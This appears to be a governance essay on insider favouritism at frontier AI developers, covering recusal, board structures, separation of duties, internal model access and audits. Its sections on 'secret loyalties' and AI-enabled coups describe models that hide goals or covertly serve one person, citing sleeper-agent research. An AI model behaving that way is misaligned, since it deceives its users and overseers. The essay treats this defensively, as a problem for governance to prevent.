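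The next step is to name a substitute, and a recusal can easily become a formality if the substitute answers to the person stepping aside. If OpenAI's chief executive hands a release decision to a subordinate, for example, the subordinate still depends on him for pay and promotion, much as Enron's negotiators depended on Andrew Fastow. A company should choose substitutes in advance, by position, and the chief executive's substitute should be an independent director.

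OpenAI followed a procedure of this kind in a commercial deal. When it announced a partnership with Reddit in May 2024, it disclosed that Sam Altman, its chief executive, was a Reddit shareholder. It also said that its chief operating officer had led the deal and its independent directors had approved it. The directors' approval was the better safeguard, since a chief operating officer normally works for the chief executive. The deal didn't involve a safety rule, but the same steps would work if another company Altman had invested in asked to use an unreleased model.

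The exception register or the minutes should record the stake, who judged it, who replaced the person who had it, and when that person left the discussion. The time matters because someone who withdraws just before the vote may already have persuaded the others.

### What disclosure does without recusal

Experiments give some reason to doubt that declaring a stake is enough. A company might hope to stop there, because others could allow for the stake and the most knowledgeable person could still take part in the decision.

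In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked students to estimate the value of coins in jars. The estimators saw each jar only briefly and from a distance, but got advice from other students who could examine the jars more closely. In one group, advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate. In the other two groups, advisers earned more when the estimate was high, and only one of these groups' estimators were told about this conflict.

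Advisers with no conflict of interest suggested about $16.50 on average, those with an undisclosed conflict about $20, and those with a disclosed conflict about $24. The estimators discounted the advice more when they knew about the conflict, but not by enough to offset the higher suggestions. Their average estimates were about $14 when the adviser had no conflict, $17 when the conflict was undisclosed and $18 when it was disclosed. Disclosure therefore left the people it was supposed to protect with worse estimates and lower earnings.

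The researchers offered two explanations. An adviser may exaggerate because he expects the listener to discount his advice, or he may feel free to mislead a listener who has been warned. Either could happen when an executive tells a safety committee that his bonus depends on a launch and then argues for the launch. The committee would know to discount his argument, but not by how much.

The students in the experiment were strangers playing for small sums, and the advisers had no reputation to protect, whereas executives argue before the same committee repeatedly, and the committee can ask somebody else for advice. The experiment is still good evidence against relying on a declaration alone.

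The students also could not get rid of the conflict. In the three experiments in Sah and Loewenstein's *Nothing to Declare* (2014), advisers could choose whether to take on a conflict. Those who would have to disclose it were more likely to turn it down, and so gave less biased advice. Voluntary disclosure had a similar effect, apparently because advisers liked being able to report that they had no conflict.

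The two papers are compatible, and together they suggest that disclosure will help when people can give up the stake they disclose. An executive can sell shares in a customer or refuse a bonus tied to a launch date, and may well do so if colleagues will read about it. Other stakes are hard or impossible to give up, such as being a founder or someone's sister. For those, the company needs recusal or an outside decision-maker.

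### When everyone senior owns shares

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 shows how large a shared stake can be. At the offer price of $83 a share, each of its seven co-founders held stock worth about $20 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are worth about $20 billion each*. It also cites a CNBC report that the typical employee could be worth more than $40 million.

Suppose that delaying a model for safety reasons would lower the share price by 1 per cent. Each founder would lose about $200 million on paper, and the typical employee about $400,000. Replacing a founder with an employee as the decision-maker would make the stake 500 times smaller, but the employee may care more about losing $400,000 than the founder does about losing $200 million. Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that the founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. This should weaken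 their personal motive to avoid a delay, though a donor still wants to have more to give.

Shareholders have a reason to be careful, because a catastrophe could destroy the company. But they have a stake in much of the gain and only some of the risk, since they can lose no more than their shares are worth, while the people harmed by a dangerous model could lose far more.

The US Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *United States v. Will* (1980), a dispute over federal judges' pay in which every judge who could hear the case had a stake. It applied the "rule of necessity", under which a judge with an interest may decide a case if nobody else can. An AI company can't rely on this argument as easily, because it can appoint people who own no shares.

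Such people could hold a veto over releases above a danger threshold and receive a fixed fee that doesn't depend on the share price. They will know less about the model than the staff, so they need their own advisers and direct access to test results. The company can also reduce what insiders gain from a particular decision. It could ban launch bonuses, pay safety reviewers in cash instead of new shares, and stop anyone who approved a release from selling stock for six months afterwards. The ban on sales would at least give problems time to surface before the approver can sell.

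An executive without equity can still have a stake in the company's decisions. Altman told a Senate hearing in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, but he had investments in companies that did business with it, including Reddit. A chief executive's reputation also depends on how well the company's products do, which a conflict-of-interest form can do little to change.

### OpenAI's committee and its two boards

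OpenAI's first Safety and Security Committee, announced in May 2024, included Sam Altman, the chief executive whose decisions it would review. Fortune (2024) reported that he sat on it with three other directors, Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. The committee's first task was to review OpenAI's safety processes over 90 days and then make recommendations to the full board. Altman left that September, when the committee became independent under Zico Kolter.

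The committee's position changed again in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised to raise money more easily. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, now controls a for-profit public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors may weigh a public purpose against shareholders' returns. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the plan and agreed, on conditions, not to object. The Delaware Attorney General (2025) hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser for her review, and wanted to ensure that the safety mission took priority over the for-profit's financial interests.

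The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains the main terms, and Delaware's are largely the same:

- On safety and security, the for-profit's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, and not stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest".
- The committee belongs to the nonprofit, and a contract gives it "an effective approval right" over the for-profit's actions on safety and security.
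- It can halt a release even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- Its chair sits on the nonprofit's board only. He may observe every board and committee meeting at the for-profit and receives the information its directors regularly get.
- Within a year, at least one more director must serve on the nonprofit's board alone.

Kolter's observer seat is a sensible design. He hears what the for-profit's directors hear but doesn't vote on its business, so he never has to weigh a launch as a director and then judge it as chair of the safety committee. The committee's power to halt a model even when it is within the thresholds is also useful, because managers can't prevent a halt by interpreting a threshold generously.

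The weak point is the overlap between the boards. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by advocacy groups critical of the restructuring, reported in September 2026 that Kolter was still the only director who did not sit on both boards. Every other member of his committee also helped to run the for-profit, and the memorandum doesn't require a majority of the committee to be free of that tie. The rule that members consider only the mission formally addresses this conflict, but nobody can observe what a director considers. A director who sincerely believes that OpenAI must stay ahead to fulfil its mission can approve the profitable option without breaking the rule. Directors on both boards must take yearly training on their duties, given by the for-profit's compliance chief and outside lawyers.

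Christiano's appointment seems to meet the condition about a second director. He joins the nonprofit's board and the safety committee, and will be a non-voting observer at the for-profit. A careful procedure would also record his ties to AI developers. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, so the company should ask whether he kept any equity, and he was a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust until 2024. Because these ties come with the expertise that makes him useful, he should stay on the committee and declare more.

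David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that OpenAI profiles on its website as customers, Not For Private Gain noted. A customer may gain from getting a model early, so both men should withdraw from any decision on early access for customers, but excluding them from every release decision would be excessive. The memorandum requires most of the for-profit's directors to be independent but lets the for-profit's board decide who qualifies, and OpenAI has not published the details of its conflict-of-interest policy.

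Opinions differ on whether the nonprofit uses its power. When the deal was announced, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer group, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the for-profit. Some evidence has since emerged. Kolter, who had refused to comment in 2025, testified in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models, that its requests for more data had delayed others, and that it had met no pushback. Without the dates and reasons, though, outsiders can't tell whether either requested delay hurt OpenAI.

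The committee's members are part-time directors, and it may also lack staff of its own. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it has any. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing the investigation of the Hugging Face breach, but it is not publicly known whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier failures to contain the models. The committee's remit is also unclear. Fortune reported that Kolter described it to the Associated Press as "the entire swath of safety and security issues", but the contract that defines the approval right is not public. The easiest improvement would be to publish that contract.

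### Anthropic's trust and its safety officer

Anthropic tried to have people without a stake choose directors from a position above the board. It argued that the main ways corporate law holds directors to account all push them to put stockholders' financial interests first, so it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its listing, describes the trustees as "financially disinterested" and sets out their power to elect and remove a majority of the board.

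A trustee with no shares can appoint a director who has some, so the Trust's independence doesn't guarantee the board's. The split of seats matters too. Shortly before the listing, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) described a board of seven seats. The Trust elected four, one of which was vacant, and investors elected one. The other two directors were the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela, the company's president. The chief executive had the deciding vote in a tie.

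With that seat vacant, recusal could have changed the result of a vote. If the three directors chosen by the Trust had opposed an amendment to the safety policy and the other three had supported it, Dario Amodei could have broken the tie in its favour. If the Amodeis had recused themselves, the amendment would have lost by three votes to one. There is no report of such a vote.

After the listing, the co-founders' own company has 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors the Trust does not choose. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If so, the disinterested trustees keep their power only as long as people with very large stakes let them.

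The Trust also shows how a company that insists on outsiders can give up expertise in AI. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health, and another appointee, Ben Bernanke, is a former head of the US central bank. Anthropic presents the Trust as a check on how it develops and deploys AI, but thezvi thinks it looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Trustees who aren't specialists can still ask who gains from a decision, but they would need independent technical help to judge whether a model is safe.

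Family ties affect who can stand in for whom. Daniela Amodei chairs the board that supervises her brother and sits on the committee that nominates directors, which Nasdaq rules would normally require to be independent. Anthropic is using an exemption for companies with a controlling shareholder, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), which carried a Reuters report. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to design the company's first safety policy and later joined its staff, has publicly disclosed that he is married to Daniela Amodei. If one of the three has to withdraw from a decision, neither of the others should take over, even though none of this is evidence of a favour. Reed Hastings, the lead independent director, would be a better substitute, as would Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, the two members of the board's safety and risk committee, who both come from outside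 the company.

The gap is wider for ordinary safety decisions, which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make together. Sam McCandlish and then Jared Kaplan, both co-founders, held the officer's post. Requiring two signatures protects against one person doing a private favour, but two founders with about $20 billion each in Anthropic stock share the same interest in a launch. Anthropic bans financial interests for the outside reviewers of its risk reports, who only advise, but not for the two people who decide.

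The founders may not see this as a conflict. They believe that Anthropic can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). They may be right, but a person with that belief will seldom notice a difference between what is good for safety and what is good for the share price, so a second signature from somebody without shares would be worth having. Anthropic could require a member of the safety and risk committee who owns no stock to approve any release above a capability threshold.

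### Google DeepMind and xAI

Google DeepMind relies on internal councils run by executives. In April 2025 it said that its AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, recommends safety measures, and that its Responsibility and Safety Council, co-chaired by chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim, reviews projects. The *Frontier Safety Framework* doesn't name the role or group that approves a release, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone without a stake takes part in the decision. A single model is a smaller part of Alphabet's business than of Anthropic's, so a launch probably affects the value of employees' shares less at Google DeepMind, although their careers and bonuses may still depend on it.

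At xAI, the difficulty is keeping the owner, Elon Musk, out of decisions in which he has a stake. In March 2025 he announced that xAI had bought X, the social network he also controlled, which put him on both sides of the deal. He could also be on both sides of a safety decision if one of his other companies wanted an unreleased model or looser limits on Grok. xAI appears to have no equivalent of OpenAI's committee or Anthropic's Trust, and anyone inside the company who decided in Musk's place would work for him. To handle such a request, xAI would need a decision-maker Musk can't dismiss, such as an outside reviewer with a fixed contract and the power to refuse.

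## Dividing control over models, safeguards and releases

A person who is recused from a decision keeps their access to the company's systems. An executive who withdraws from a vote on a partner's request could still hand over the model if his account allows it. *Separation of duties* divides a sensitive task so that no one can complete it alone. Banks and armed forces have long practised it, sometimes calling it "the two-man rule". Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, trace an early argument for using it in computing to Roger Needham, who observed in 1973 that a lock with two keys still holds if one keyholder is careless, deceived or dishonest.

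### How many people a task should take

Clark and Wilson's influential 1987 paper on computer security for businesses used the example of buying goods, where different people place the order, check the invoice against it, confirm that the right goods arrived, and authorise payment. Using four people may be more than a company needs. Li and colleagues suggest two looser rules: it must take at least three people to complete all four steps, and nobody may both order goods and authorise payment for them.

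Their general definition covers any task. Suppose the task needs n permissions, p₁ to pₙ, and the company wants it to take at least k people, where k is more than 1 and no more than n. The rule holds if, for every group of k − 1 people,

(permissions of person 1) ∪ … ∪ (permissions of person k − 1) ⊉ {p₁, …, pₙ}

The symbol ∪ means the group pools its permissions, and ⊉ means the pool doesn't contain everything on the right. Any group smaller than k therefore lacks at least one permission.

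Suppose a company forbids anyone from both placing orders and authorising payments, and requires at least three people for every purchase. Alice can confirm deliveries and authorise payments, while Bob can place orders and check invoices. This satisfies the first rule but breaks the second, because the two of them together hold all four permissions needed to make a purchase. Checking each person's permissions separately would not reveal the problem.

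Companies usually grant permissions through roles, such as "accountant" or "engineer", and forbid any one person to hold certain roles together. Li and colleagues stress that such a ban is only a means to an end. If the company later adds a permission to one of the roles, the ban may stay in force without protecting anything. And if a single role carries every permission, no ban on combining roles can help. At an AI developer, that role might be an old administrator account whose permissions nobody has reduced since the company was small.

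Checking what people can actually do is safer. For a company with 5,000 staff, a rule of two means checking 5,000 individuals, and a rule of three means checking about 12.5 million pairs, which a computer can do quickly. A rule of six would mean checking about 26 million billion groups of five. Li and colleagues proved that the general problem belongs to a class that no known method can always solve quickly. This shouldn't affect an AI developer much, since it would rarely need a rule above three. But it would have to repeat the check whenever somebody changed jobs or gained a permission.

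### Separating roles or separating occasions

Under *static* separation of duties, nobody may hold two conflicting roles, while under *dynamic* separation a person may hold both but not use both on the same item.

*Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems* (Sandhu, 1990) illustrates the dynamic form with a cheque. One clerk prepares a voucher, a supervisor approves it, and a different clerk issues the cheque. A clerk can prepare some vouchers and issue cheques for others, but can't do both for the same voucher. The system enforces this by storing the names of everyone who has worked on each voucher and blocking the clerk who prepared it from issuing the cheque.

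The static form is simpler because it doesn't need that history, but a job change can defeat it. In an example from Li and colleagues, an employee orders goods, loses the permission to order, gains the permission to pay, and then pays for his own order without ever having held both permissions at once. Similarly, a researcher might train a model, move to the testing team a month later and test her own work. A developer therefore needs a record of who worked on each model, even if it mostly relies on the static form.

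The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes a widely used catalogue of security controls called SP 800-53. Its control on separation of duties requires an organisation to document which duties need separating and set up system access to match. It mostly leaves the choice of duties to the organisation, but specifies that the security staff who administer access should not also administer audit functions. Static separation, in which no one may hold both roles, suits that pair because someone who could both grant access and edit the record of it could hide any favour. Dynamic separation, in which someone may hold both roles but not use both on the same piece of work, suits code review because researchers need to write code and also review their colleagues' code.

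Simon and Zurko complained in 1997 that separation of duty had no single accepted meaning. A developer that claims to separate duties therefore tells outsiders little unless it also specifies the task, the permissions and the number of people required.

### Eight duties at an AI developer

The table suggests who could carry out the duties that matter most for insider favouritism, and who should check them.

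| Duty | Who carries it out | Who checks it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing the rules for the model's behaviour | Policy team | Safety staff, who approve each change; all employees can read the text |
| Making the training data | Data team, working from the approved rules | A reviewer who wrote neither the rules nor the data |
| Training the model | Training team, using approved data and code | A second engineer, who reviews the code |
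| Testing it | Evaluation team that doesn't report to the training team | Outside evaluators, who repeat the most important tests |
| Changing a live model's instructions | Product engineer | An engineer from another team, before the change takes effect |
| Holding the weights | Security team | Two people who authorise each copy, neither of them the requester |
| Granting access to guardrail-free models | Safety team approves; security team issues the access | A separate team, which keeps the logs |
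| Approving release | The decider named in the safety framework | A director or outsider with a veto |

People can move between teams and discuss their work freely, as long as they can't complete two conflicting steps for the same model, so a developer doesn't need eight sealed departments. The formal definition helps a developer decide how strict to be. Access to a guardrail-free model, for example, requires permission to approve the request, to issue the access and to control the log. With k set at 2, nobody could do all three alone, but two friendly colleagues in safety and security might manage it together if one of them could also edit the log. Setting k at 3 would mean they needed a third person.

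Separating the decision to release a model from the act of releasing it is especially useful. The chief executive may have the authority to approve a launch but no account that can carry it out. The engineers who can carry it out would have to use a system that accepts only models with every required approval on file. For the launch Mira Murati testified about, such a system would have required the safety board's own sign-off, regardless of what Sam Altman said about the lawyers' view.

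### Why internal models run with fewer safeguards

Access matters most for the models that only staff can use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains why companies often run these models with fewer safeguards than their public products. The company controls the computers and knows which employees are using the model, so it accepts more risk in return for better performance. A model that doesn't refuse requests is also more useful to researchers.

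Internal models may also be able to take more actions than public ones. Kwon and Casper give the examples of reading private code, writing experimental code and launching training runs, which a public chatbot normally doesn't do inside its developer's network. In some companies, staff can change an internal model's standing instructions or connect it to other AI systems.

Staff often have a model well before the public does. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, note that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its launch. Anthropic began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, internally on 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April. Versions of Mythos Preview without safeguards existed alongside the standard one during training. Anthropic used one in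 a trial measuring how much the model helped people with virology protocols, which is a good reason to have such a version.

Knowing its users protects a company well against anonymous criminals but much less against favouritism, because the people who benefit from favouritism are the ones the decision-makers know best. If the company relies on trust instead of a filter, it should at least record whom it trusted, with what, and for how long.

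Delaney and colleagues distinguish three kinds of access: using a model through an interface, fine-tuning it (training it further on new examples), and accessing its weights directly. Each needs its own list of people allowed to use it. Fine-tuning is the hardest to control, because technical staff do it constantly in ordinary research and it can change how closely a model follows its rules. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) suggest logging all fine-tuning or automatically testing models afterwards, but they acknowledge that neither is a proven solution.

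One proposal gives developers three options for handling models without guardrails. A developer could create such a model only when a particular evaluation needs it and delete it afterwards. It could provide the model only through an interface that logs and monitors use. Or it could require several people to approve access.

Deleting a model is the strongest protection against favours, since nobody can then give an executive access to it. But a developer that tests dangerous capabilities every few weeks would have to keep rebuilding the same model, so it may reasonably prefer to keep one behind an interface that logs use and requires two approvers.

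The NIST catalogue adds the principle of *least privilege*, under which people get only the access their assigned work requires, and the organisation regularly reviews whether they still need it. One optional control bars outsiders from privileged access. But NIST counts guest researchers and contractors as part of the organisation, so a developer should also control who can give a partner's employee insider status.

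### Controls that hold against the chief executive

Davidson and colleagues argue that it is dangerous for an AI company to assume, as most security measures do, that managers can be trusted. They fear that a few people could one day use very capable AI to seize control of a country, because AI systems could replace the soldiers, officials and employees whose cooperation such a plan has always needed. Executives could get exclusive use of the best models by claiming that security or productivity required it. Davidson and colleagues therefore conclude that controls on models without guardrails must hold against "even the most senior insiders".

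This scenario is much more extreme than a favour for an investor, and it depends on AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as strategy and weapons design. Davidson and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that the systems of the time were too limited to help much with a coup, though AI has improved a great deal since then. The case for binding executives doesn't depend on the coup scenario, because an executive would use the same permission to lend a guardrail-free model to a friend as to use one in a coup. The company can remove that permission simply to prevent such favours.

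Controls may be useful even if a chief executive could order staff to remove them. Davidson and colleagues accept that a powerful leader could remove many of their safeguards, but reply that doing so takes effort and may provoke resistance from others who would lose influence. They also think that many people who would misuse power are opportunists, who act only if they happen to get an easy chance. That seems right for small favours too, since an executive who would never order an engineer to disable a security system might well use access he already has.

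Restricting a chief executive's access would still leave her the authority to run the company, which answers a second objection, that she is responsible for it and needs to be able to act. The head of a bank decides on its largest loans without being able to move the money from her own computer. Under the principle of least privilege, a chief executive would normally have no permission to copy weights, edit logs or use a model without guardrails, and would have to file a request like anyone else.

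These controls also have to work when an executive pressures the staff who enforce them. A security engineer who refuses the chief executive may fear for his job, so the board could require its own consent before anyone dismisses the head of security. The board's safety committee could also approve changes to the access system, since an executive who couldn't get an exception might otherwise have the system quietly redesigned.

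Current practice probably falls short of this, at least for the most skilled insiders. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, quoted by Delaney and colleagues, said that its ASL-3 protections still did not cover threats from these insiders because stopping them "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". An executive who asks for access should be easier to stop than an expert thief backed by a government, as long as someone can refuse the request.

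Access limits can also be too strict. Applying least privilege tends to leave a company's best model in the hands of very few people, which is the concentration that Davidson and colleagues worry about. They want many employees, outside auditors and several parts of government to share access to the most useful capabilities, with closer limits on those that help with weapons or hacking. A company can mostly meet both aims by giving most of its staff the version with safeguards soon after training and restricting the version without them to a few testers. Executives should not be able to use a model for weeks while the company's own safety researchers can't.

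### Models made secretly loyal to one person

Davidson and colleagues' most unusual concern is a model with a *secret loyalty*, which would appear to follow its published rules while covertly advancing the interests of one person or a small group. This would be an extreme form of insider favouritism. The beneficiaries would never need to request an exception, and customers who relied on the model would unknowingly be helping them. The instruction that reportedly shielded Elon Musk from criticism in Grok was far cruder, since it was a piece of text that other staff could read and delete.

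Davidson and colleagues think that company leaders are the most dangerous source of secret loyalties, especially once AI systems do most of the work of building new models. Few humans would then be able to notice a secret loyalty, and one generation of models could pass it on to the next. The idea has some experimental support: researchers have built "sleeper agents", demonstration models that hide a goal until they can act on it. Getting such a model past a developer's tests and into a government department would take much more than building one in a laboratory. Davidson and colleagues also don't say how many leaders would want to seize power.

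Separation of duties can make a secret loyalty harder to create. Davidson and colleagues suggest dividing the work among four teams:

- one writes the rules for the model's behaviour;
- one writes general-purpose code that turns any such rules into training data;
- one uses that code to make the data for a particular model;
- one trains the model.

Someone restricted to one of these teams would have much less influence over the result than someone who could work on every stage. More than one person should also review all code used in development, although Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that two people could still conspire.

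They also recommend taking a digital fingerprint of each model as soon as training ends. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the model's weights, and it changes if anyone alters them. The company would store copies in several safe places and regularly compare them with a new fingerprint of the model in use. This can reveal tampering after training but not during it, so the division between teams is still necessary.

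Outside checks depend heavily on what the checkers can see. In an experiment by Marks and colleagues, cited by Davidson and colleagues, researchers with access to a model's training data found its hidden objective, while a team that could only question the model did not. The team that trains a model should therefore not control which data the checkers receive.

#### When AI does the work

Separation of duties relies on different steps needing different people, and automation reduces that need. Kwon and Casper cite a statement by Anthropic's chief executive that AI already writes most of the company's code. If one manager's AI agents write the training code, review it and run the tests, that manager controls all three steps, even though the records may list a separate agent for each.

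In 1990, Sandhu argued that separate programs should prepare, approve and issue a payment, and that no programmer should be able to change all three programs. Some people had argued that a single program could do all of this once a computer made the decisions, provided that the programmer didn't operate it. Davidson and colleagues similarly conclude that different human teams should control different stages of AI development, even after full automation.

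When counting to k, then, a developer should count the people who can instruct or alter an AI reviewer, not the reviewer itself. An AI reviewer can still be very useful because it can read every change at any hour, but it shouldn't take instructions from the person whose work it reviews.

### How much a second reviewer adds

The benefit of a second reviewer depends on whether the two reviewers decide independently. If each has a 10 per cent chance of giving in to an improper request, and their decisions are independent, the chance that both give in is 1 per cent (0.1 × 0.1).

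Now suppose that they share a boss, who sways both of them 5 per cent of the time. In the other 95 per cent of cases they decide independently, as before. The probability that the request passes is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595

or about 6 per cent. The shared boss has made the pair roughly six times less reliable, although each reviewer is just as careful as before when the boss stays out of it.

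Adding a third reviewer under the same boss barely helps, because the boss still sways all three 5 per cent of the time. Replacing one of the original two with somebody the boss can't influence helps much more. The reviewer who still works for the boss gives in 14.5 per cent of the time (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1) and the outsider 10 per cent, so both give in only 1.45 per cent of the time.

| Reviewers | Improper requests that pass, per 1,000 |
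| --- | --- |
| Two, independent | 10 |
| Two, with the same boss | about 60 |
| Three, with the same boss | about 51 |
| One under the boss and one outsider | about 15 |

The rates are invented, and nobody has published real ones for AI developers, but the ordering would stay the same across a wide range of other rates. OpenAI lists "multi-party approval" among its protections for unreleased weights. Two subordinates of the same vice-president would meet that description, and so would one employee and one person who answers only to the board, but the second pair protects far better against a superior seeking a favour. At most companies every reporting line leads to the chief executive, so the independent reviewer for requests that would benefit the chief executive has to come from the board or from outside the company.

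Even without pressure from a boss, two reviewers can each become less careful because they expect the other to check. If this raises each reviewer's chance of giving in from 0.1 to 0.2, the probability that both give in rises from 0.01 to 0.04. They should therefore record their decisions separately, before seeing each other's.

Adding reviewers also blocks more sound requests. If each reviewer wrongly refuses a sound request 5 per cent of the time, two independent reviewers will stop about 10 per cent of sound requests, and three will stop about 14 per cent. A quick way to appeal or resubmit makes these refusals more bearable.

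### Emergencies, small teams and research speed

#### Emergencies

A separate NIST control, dual authorisation, requires two authorised people to approve certain actions. The control's text, reprinted in G5 Cyber Security's *NIST SP 800-53*, tells organisations to consider the risk of waiting for a second person when they need an immediate response. An engineer shouldn't have to search for a colleague before stopping a live model that starts giving dangerous answers at night.

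A developer can solve much of this problem by letting one person take emergency actions that add protection, such as shutting a model down, cancelling somebody's access or restoring the last approved instructions. Issuing new instructions, granting new access or copying the weights would still take two people. Somebody could abuse the power to shut models down, for example to sabotage a rival team's launch, but colleagues would notice quickly and could reverse the shutdown. For the few emergencies that require more access, the two people on call can grant it for a short time.

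#### Small teams

A developer may employ only a few people who understand a particular biological test, and one of them may be away. Sandhu proposed letting a supervisor do a clerk's job when staff were short, and using the record on each voucher to stop supervisors from approving their own work. Without that record, he warned, letting seniors take over junior roles would be "extremely dangerous". The same rule would let the head of training help to run an evaluation, as long as someone else signed off the result.

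Sandhu also proposed letting a clerk take over formal responsibility for a step the supervisor had already done, so that the supervisor could then approve the voucher. This saves time with routine payments, but it is a poor idea for safety tests, because the person taking over may not have checked anything. That person should repeat the test, or at least its most important part.

If nobody else in the company is qualified, an outside evaluator can be the second person. Giving an outsider secure access takes time, so a developer should arrange this before it is in a hurry to launch.

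#### Collusion

Separation of duties can't protect a rule if enough people agree to break it together, but it forces an insider to persuade more people, any of whom might refuse or report the approach. NIST suggests rotating the people who give dual authorisation, much as Tirole suggested moving supervisors around. Rotation loses some expertise, since a reviewer who has just learned the work has to leave it. A developer could limit that loss by drawing the second reviewer for each request at random from a pool of qualified people, instead of moving people between jobs.

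#### Research speed

Sandhu warned that people will look for ways round security that gets in the way of their jobs. His example was a firm with a few dozen clerks and a bank account with hundreds of entries. Requiring a different person for every entry would paralyse the firm. He instead proposed separating duties on each voucher, which passes through a few steps and is then finished, and letting the account change only as a result of those vouchers.

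Kwon and Casper point out that internal models don't have fixed release dates as public products do, so companies can keep changing them. A developer can't assign a new person to every change made over a year, but it can require someone other than the author to approve each important change, and keep a record of both people with the model.

Suppose a company gets 20 requests a month for guardrail-free models, and each takes two reviewers half an hour. The total is a negligible 20 hours of work a month. If the same company gave 20 minutes of human review to each of 10,000 monthly code changes, it would need about 3,300 hours, or roughly 21 full-time reviewers. A sensible policy would separate duties fully for access, weights, live instructions and releases, and keep the most careful code review for code that shapes a model's training and safeguards.

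Davidson and colleagues agree that many of their measures would slow research, and they warn that the clumsiest will be the easiest for a future leader to justify removing. They add that detailed logs create a legal risk because a court could demand them. That risk is real, but it is a weak reason for a company not to keep logs of its most dangerous models. The logs could also clear an executive of a false accusation, and auditors will need them to check the exception register.

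### Testing the controls and reporting who has access

A company's systems may not enforce its written rules about who may do what. Davidson and colleagues recommend that a designated team try to get unauthorised access to guardrail-free models under realistic conditions. In a related exercise, David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and security for internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*). A test for favouritism would also check how staff respond when a request appears to come from a senior executive.

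Outsiders know little about who can use these models. Delaney and colleagues want developers to report roughly how many employees and contractors have each kind of access, and how many can use versions with reduced safeguards. They recommend giving most of this information to regulators in confidence, since details of the defences could help a malicious employee. Charnock and colleagues would also have developers report the seniority of the people with access, and the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews. They favour general summaries for the public and fuller details for regulators and trusted third parties.

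Disclosing the seniority of people with access would reveal more about insider favouritism. If 30 people can use a model without guardrails, they might be 30 testers, or 25 testers and five executives with no testing to do. A developer could publish the number of executives, investors and partners with access without describing its security measures, and would have good reason to do so if the number were zero.

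## Auditing how the rules were applied

Nobody can tell from an exception register alone whether it is complete. If a manager does a friend a favour and doesn't record it, the register looks the same as if the favour had never happened. An auditor can find the favour by comparing the register with records the manager doesn't control, such as access logs.

A developer's *internal audit* unit, which checks the company's controls and reports to the board rather than to the managers it checks, could examine how the rules were applied. An outside party could also do a *compliance review*, which checks whether the developer followed its own safety framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework is good enough to control the risks. Favouritism is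 a matter of how a company applies the rules it has, so compliance is the right thing to check, even though a developer with a weak framework can easily pass a compliance review.

### From the scope to the logs

Internal auditors usually rank a company's risks and spend their time on the largest, so they can easily overlook favouritism. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with invented scores, giving 15 to theft of model weights by a state and 8 to internal misuse of an unreleased model. The audits in its sample plan take 80 to 100 days each and cover a cyber evaluation, the filters that block harmful outputs, and incident response. A company that planned strictly by such scores might never audit the exceptions it makes to its safety rules. Its board could require a short audit of them every year,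 whatever the scores.

The audit's written scope should name the period, the rules and the people covered, including the chief executive. It should also include amendments to the rules and decisions that a rule does not apply. Only the board should be able to narrow the scope.

The auditor then turns vague rules into questions with definite answers. Nobody can directly check whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk, so the auditor uses questions anyone can check, such as whether the approval is dated before the release. Homewood and colleagues call a set of such checks a control framework. Writing one takes time. A company that writes its own may choose checks it already passes, so the auditor should be free to add others.

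Next, the auditor copies the register and its edit history directly from the system, because a manager who prepares an extract could leave something out. The auditor should copy the access logs, the release records and the list of weight transfers on the same day. The company has to keep all of these until they can be audited. In a sample finding by Gomez and colleagues, a company had deleted key incident data on its normal schedule before anyone investigated.

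The auditor lists every event in the logs that departed from a rule and looks for a matching entry in the register. Suppose a developer granted 42 exceptions last year, but its logs show 47 departures from the rules, so five have no entry. Two of these might be engineers testing the alarm system, and a third might be an emergency for which nobody finished the paperwork. The last two are accounts that a vice-president opened for a partner's staff. Only those two look like favours, though the missing emergency paperwork is also a breach.

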